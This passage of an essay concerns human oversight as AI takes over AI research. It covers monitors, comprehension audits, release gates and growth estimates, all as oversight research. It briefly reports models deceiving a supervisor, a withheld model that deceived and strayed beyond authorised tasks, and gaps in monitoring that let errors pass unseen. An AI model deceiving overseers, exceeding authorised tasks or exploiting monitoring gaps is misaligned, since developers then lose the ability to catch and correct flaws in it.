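The first two can run for many rounds between human reviews if people have checked the statement and the model cannot change it or the checker. New features need more attention because tests leave gaps that a model can exploit. *SlopCodeBench* also found that code can deteriorate in ways that no test detects.

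Even a perfect check of the result does not show how the model obtained it. In the experiment with the broken promise, a test could confirm that the code worked, but not that the model had deceived its supervisor to finish it. A loop that rewards only the test result may therefore improve the model's programs while making its behaviour less honest. Isolating the model from files, tools and people it does not need limits the damage, and proving theorems requires much less access than most office work.

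Most advice, persuasive writing and moral judgement has no external check that works before the next round begins. Neither does much of patent examination, litigation and peer review, the fields that concern Naito. AI raters can still read all of this work and catch many ordinary errors. But only people, or later evidence from outside the loop, can reveal the errors that the raters and the model share. People have to look for these errors in work that every AI rater has approved.

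## Human review when AI does AI research

When AI does AI research, its output includes the tests, training data and AI raters that will shape the next model. An agent might introduce a bug into the program that scores answers during training, remove a useful kind of example from a dataset, or misread an experiment and recommend the wrong training method. If nobody notices, the mistake affects the next model's training. That model then does and reviews more of the research, so one flaw can weaken both the work and the checks on it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that once a flaw has reached a model, developers have to retrain the model to remove it, and that they may never detect it.

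An error in this loop can start to grow just because AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a flaw would double with each model generation if AI did all the research, and that research led by people doesn't pass the flaw on. If AI leads 26% of the research, the loop gain is 2 × 0.26, or 0.52, and the flaw fades. At 50%, the gain is 1 and the flaw stays the same size. At 90%, the gain is 1.8, and reviewers would have to remove about 44% of the flaw in each generation to stop its growth.

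### How much of the research AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the share was under 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

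To make this estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The 26% estimate therefore depends on an AI's ratings of work by its own model family.

Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth in benchmark scores at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give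 between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, as the researchers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

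Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and says that people remain involved even though AI has automated some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded less cautious in a later interview, covered by The News International in November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

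The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Google counts code changes, while Anthropic rates kinds of task. A person still supervises and approves the tasks that Claude leads. According to both sets of figures, people direct and approve far more of the work than they do themselves.

### Review as the bottleneck

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If review takes a fifth of the time needed for a code change and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole process is only 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else took no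 time, it would be only five times faster. Any further gain would have to come from shortening review, so the pressure to shorten it rises as the AI improves.

People already see very little of what Anthropic's agents do. IT之家's report describes two automated monitors. One checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. An AI system ranks these transcripts, and only the top 50 or so, which may well be the most alarming, go to a person. If the monitor doesn't flag a certain kind of error, a person will almost never read an example of it.

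AI review finds mistakes that people miss. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. If people caught 60% of bugs and the tool caught a third of the rest, together they would catch 73%. However, Anthropic's result covers only bugs that caused incidents, and a subtle mistake in a training dataset might never cause one.

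Staff may also be losing their understanding of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

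Close review is still practical for a single project. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google engineers let a model work unattended for 11 hours to make a software framework faster. The framework had nearly 17,000 automated tests, but the engineers still reviewed the proposed optimisations themselves, accepting two and rejecting four. The accepted changes cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. A laboratory with thousands of such runs would need many more engineers to review each one as closely.

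### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check a sample of the work in depth by testing whether the people who approved it understand it. An auditor selects a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model trains. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

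The auditors study the contribution before its authors know about the audit. They then call the responsible staff at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed during development. Staff may use software to find and display material, but they have to answer without AI help. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to show that they understood it when they gave their approval.

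The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and to know the results well. It does not have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A pass can include optional advice, and a conditional pass sets a deadline for closing less serious gaps. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, and a failure must not count against them personally.

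Audits may also improve review between meetings. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully. They expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect.

### How many audits a company needs

If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, and auditors choose n of them at random, then

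chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the main example from Bodkin and colleagues, a quarter of contributions would fail. The chance that 17 random audits find no failures is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the company has a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a failure rate of 5%, the same 17 audits would have only a 58% chance of finding one, and a 99% chance would require 90 audits. The last row of the table extends their calculation to a rate of 1%.

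| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised only half the failures, 17 audits at the 25% failure rate would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, and a 99% chance would take 35 audits.

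Random audits can reveal that understanding has broken down across a company, which is their main purpose, but they are a poor way to find one particular mistake. If one contribution in 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of even selecting it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some contributions to audit based on warning signs, such as little human review or long agent runs with few questions from staff. They would keep some audits random to track whether understanding is improving.

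A team can also pass an audit and still be wrong, because the proposed grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement as grounds for recommendations, not as failures to understand. If everyone on a team believes that a flawed benchmark measures honesty, they may still be able to explain it perfectly. A complementary test, oversight red-teaming, would measure detection more directly. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's normal checks caught it.

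### Objections to comprehension audits

The exemption for the inner workings of neural networks largely answers the objection that every team would fail because nobody fully understands modern AI models. A team can know why it chose a dataset, what its code does and how it measured the result without knowing how the trained model represents the data.

Staff might also study the work just before the meeting. The short notice limits this, and auditors can look for records made at the time of the decision and ask unexpected follow-up questions. Staff who still learn enough in a few days to answer those questions have at least gained some of the understanding that the audit was supposed to ensure.

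Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. An internal auditor may face pressure to let a planned release go ahead, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a law requiring external audits by auditors the company cannot choose. Such a law would also help with competitive pressure, since a company that adopts strict audits on its own may fall behind rivals that do not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes a test of what staff understand.

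Nobody has yet piloted the audits. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would complete 22 audits in about three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. This would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At that pace, the 90 audits needed for a 5% failure rate would take almost a year, and a company might replace its models more than once in that time. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect what they had missed.

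### Release gates

A failed audit would act as a release gate, a rule that keeps a model out of use until it meets a set standard. Most existing gates test the model itself. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

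The decision to stop a release because of evidence of bad behaviour contrasts with the GPT-4o update of 2025, when OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, although it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A gate on public release comes too late to interrupt this loop if the company already uses the model for research. Bodkin and colleagues note that leading developers use new models internally before the public can, and that some recent serious incidents involved models that were never publicly deployed. A model that fails the final tests may already have written code or chosen data for its successor. To protect the successor, a gate has to apply before internal use begins, and developers have to know which parts of the new system the rejected model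 produced.

When a gate depends on the pace of research, companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

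### A delay before models do research

Another proposal, from *How to Pace the US Frontier* (Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, 2026), would give reviewers a fixed amount of time by requiring a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research. It would also limit the computing power that goes into improving capabilities.

A delay before a model starts research helps if flaws surface during it. In a simple example, each hidden flaw has the same chance of surfacing every month and takes four months to surface on average, about as long as OpenAI took to trace the goblins after first measuring them. A two-month delay would then reveal 39% of flaws, and a six-month delay 78%. If developers repaired every flaw that surfaced, the two-month delay would reduce a gain of 1.2 to 0.73.

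The example is optimistic, because a flaw that appears only when a model designs experiments or writes training code may stay hidden while the model does other work. To find such flaws, developers would need to use the delay to run realistic tests on isolated research projects whose results do not enter the next model. Waiting without such tests would lengthen each round but not reduce the growth per round.

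### Approve, automate or slow down

Supporters of mandatory human approval can argue that mistakes in AI research can do unusually widespread harm, because a faulty change to a training process can affect every model that follows, rather than a single app. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, stated in 2024 that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues would keep this rule until developers can make a strong, evidence-based case that a system is safe without it. But they consider approval meaningless if the person does not understand the work. A rule that required only a signature would slow research slightly and catch few errors.

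The case for automating review starts with volume. No workforce could read a billion agent decisions a month, but AI reviewers can read them all and, as Anthropic's retrospective test suggests, find bugs that good engineers overlook. AI research may also improve the reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic had agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The work was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power.

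That experiment also shows why the final check is hard to automate. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. A loop that used only the original score would have accepted the method. Bodkin and colleagues add that even those who want to fully automate AI research, including the start-up Recursive, acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem.

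Slowing the loop would raise coverage without adding to reviewers' work. If agents produced half as much, the same people could examine twice the share. Anthropic says it would be good to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, partly because the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors. It expects that it would slow down if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it, a more conditional position than the call for an industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) described. A company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead, and verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

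Limits on computing power might be easier to enforce than limits on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI doubles the labour and computing power stays the same, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If both double, progress is twice as fast, so AI's labour accounts for less than half of the increase in this example. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together, which would put AI's share of the acceleration below the 80% that METR estimates. The formula also implies that a cap on computing power would slow AI-led research without stopping it, since ten times the labour would still make progress 3.5 times as fast.

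Others expect the loop to slow without any rule. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that a runaway process requires three things: models have to keep improving themselves, each improvement has to make the next one larger, and no new friction can appear. He expects friction at every step. Agents are good at raising one score at a time, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Most of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Adding agents and computing power also produces more repetition and waste. Lambert therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

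Some newer evidence supports him. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a study that gave AI agents the research questions behind papers submitted to a 2026 conference, but not the papers. The human authors then graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at abandoning an approach that had failed.

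METR's findings are evidence against relying on this friction. Lambert wrote in March 2026, and by November METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Models are also improving at some of the judgements that Lambert considers hard to automate. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, then asked models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how each session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when the researcher's choice had been good, models did better only about 20% of the time.

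A single year of faster progress on well-specified tasks is consistent with both a steeper straight line and the start of an exponential curve, so it doesn't settle the dispute about pace. Even if Lambert is right, friction only gives reviewers more time between model generations. A flaw that grows by 20% per generation will keep growing at that rate unless someone uses the time to find it.
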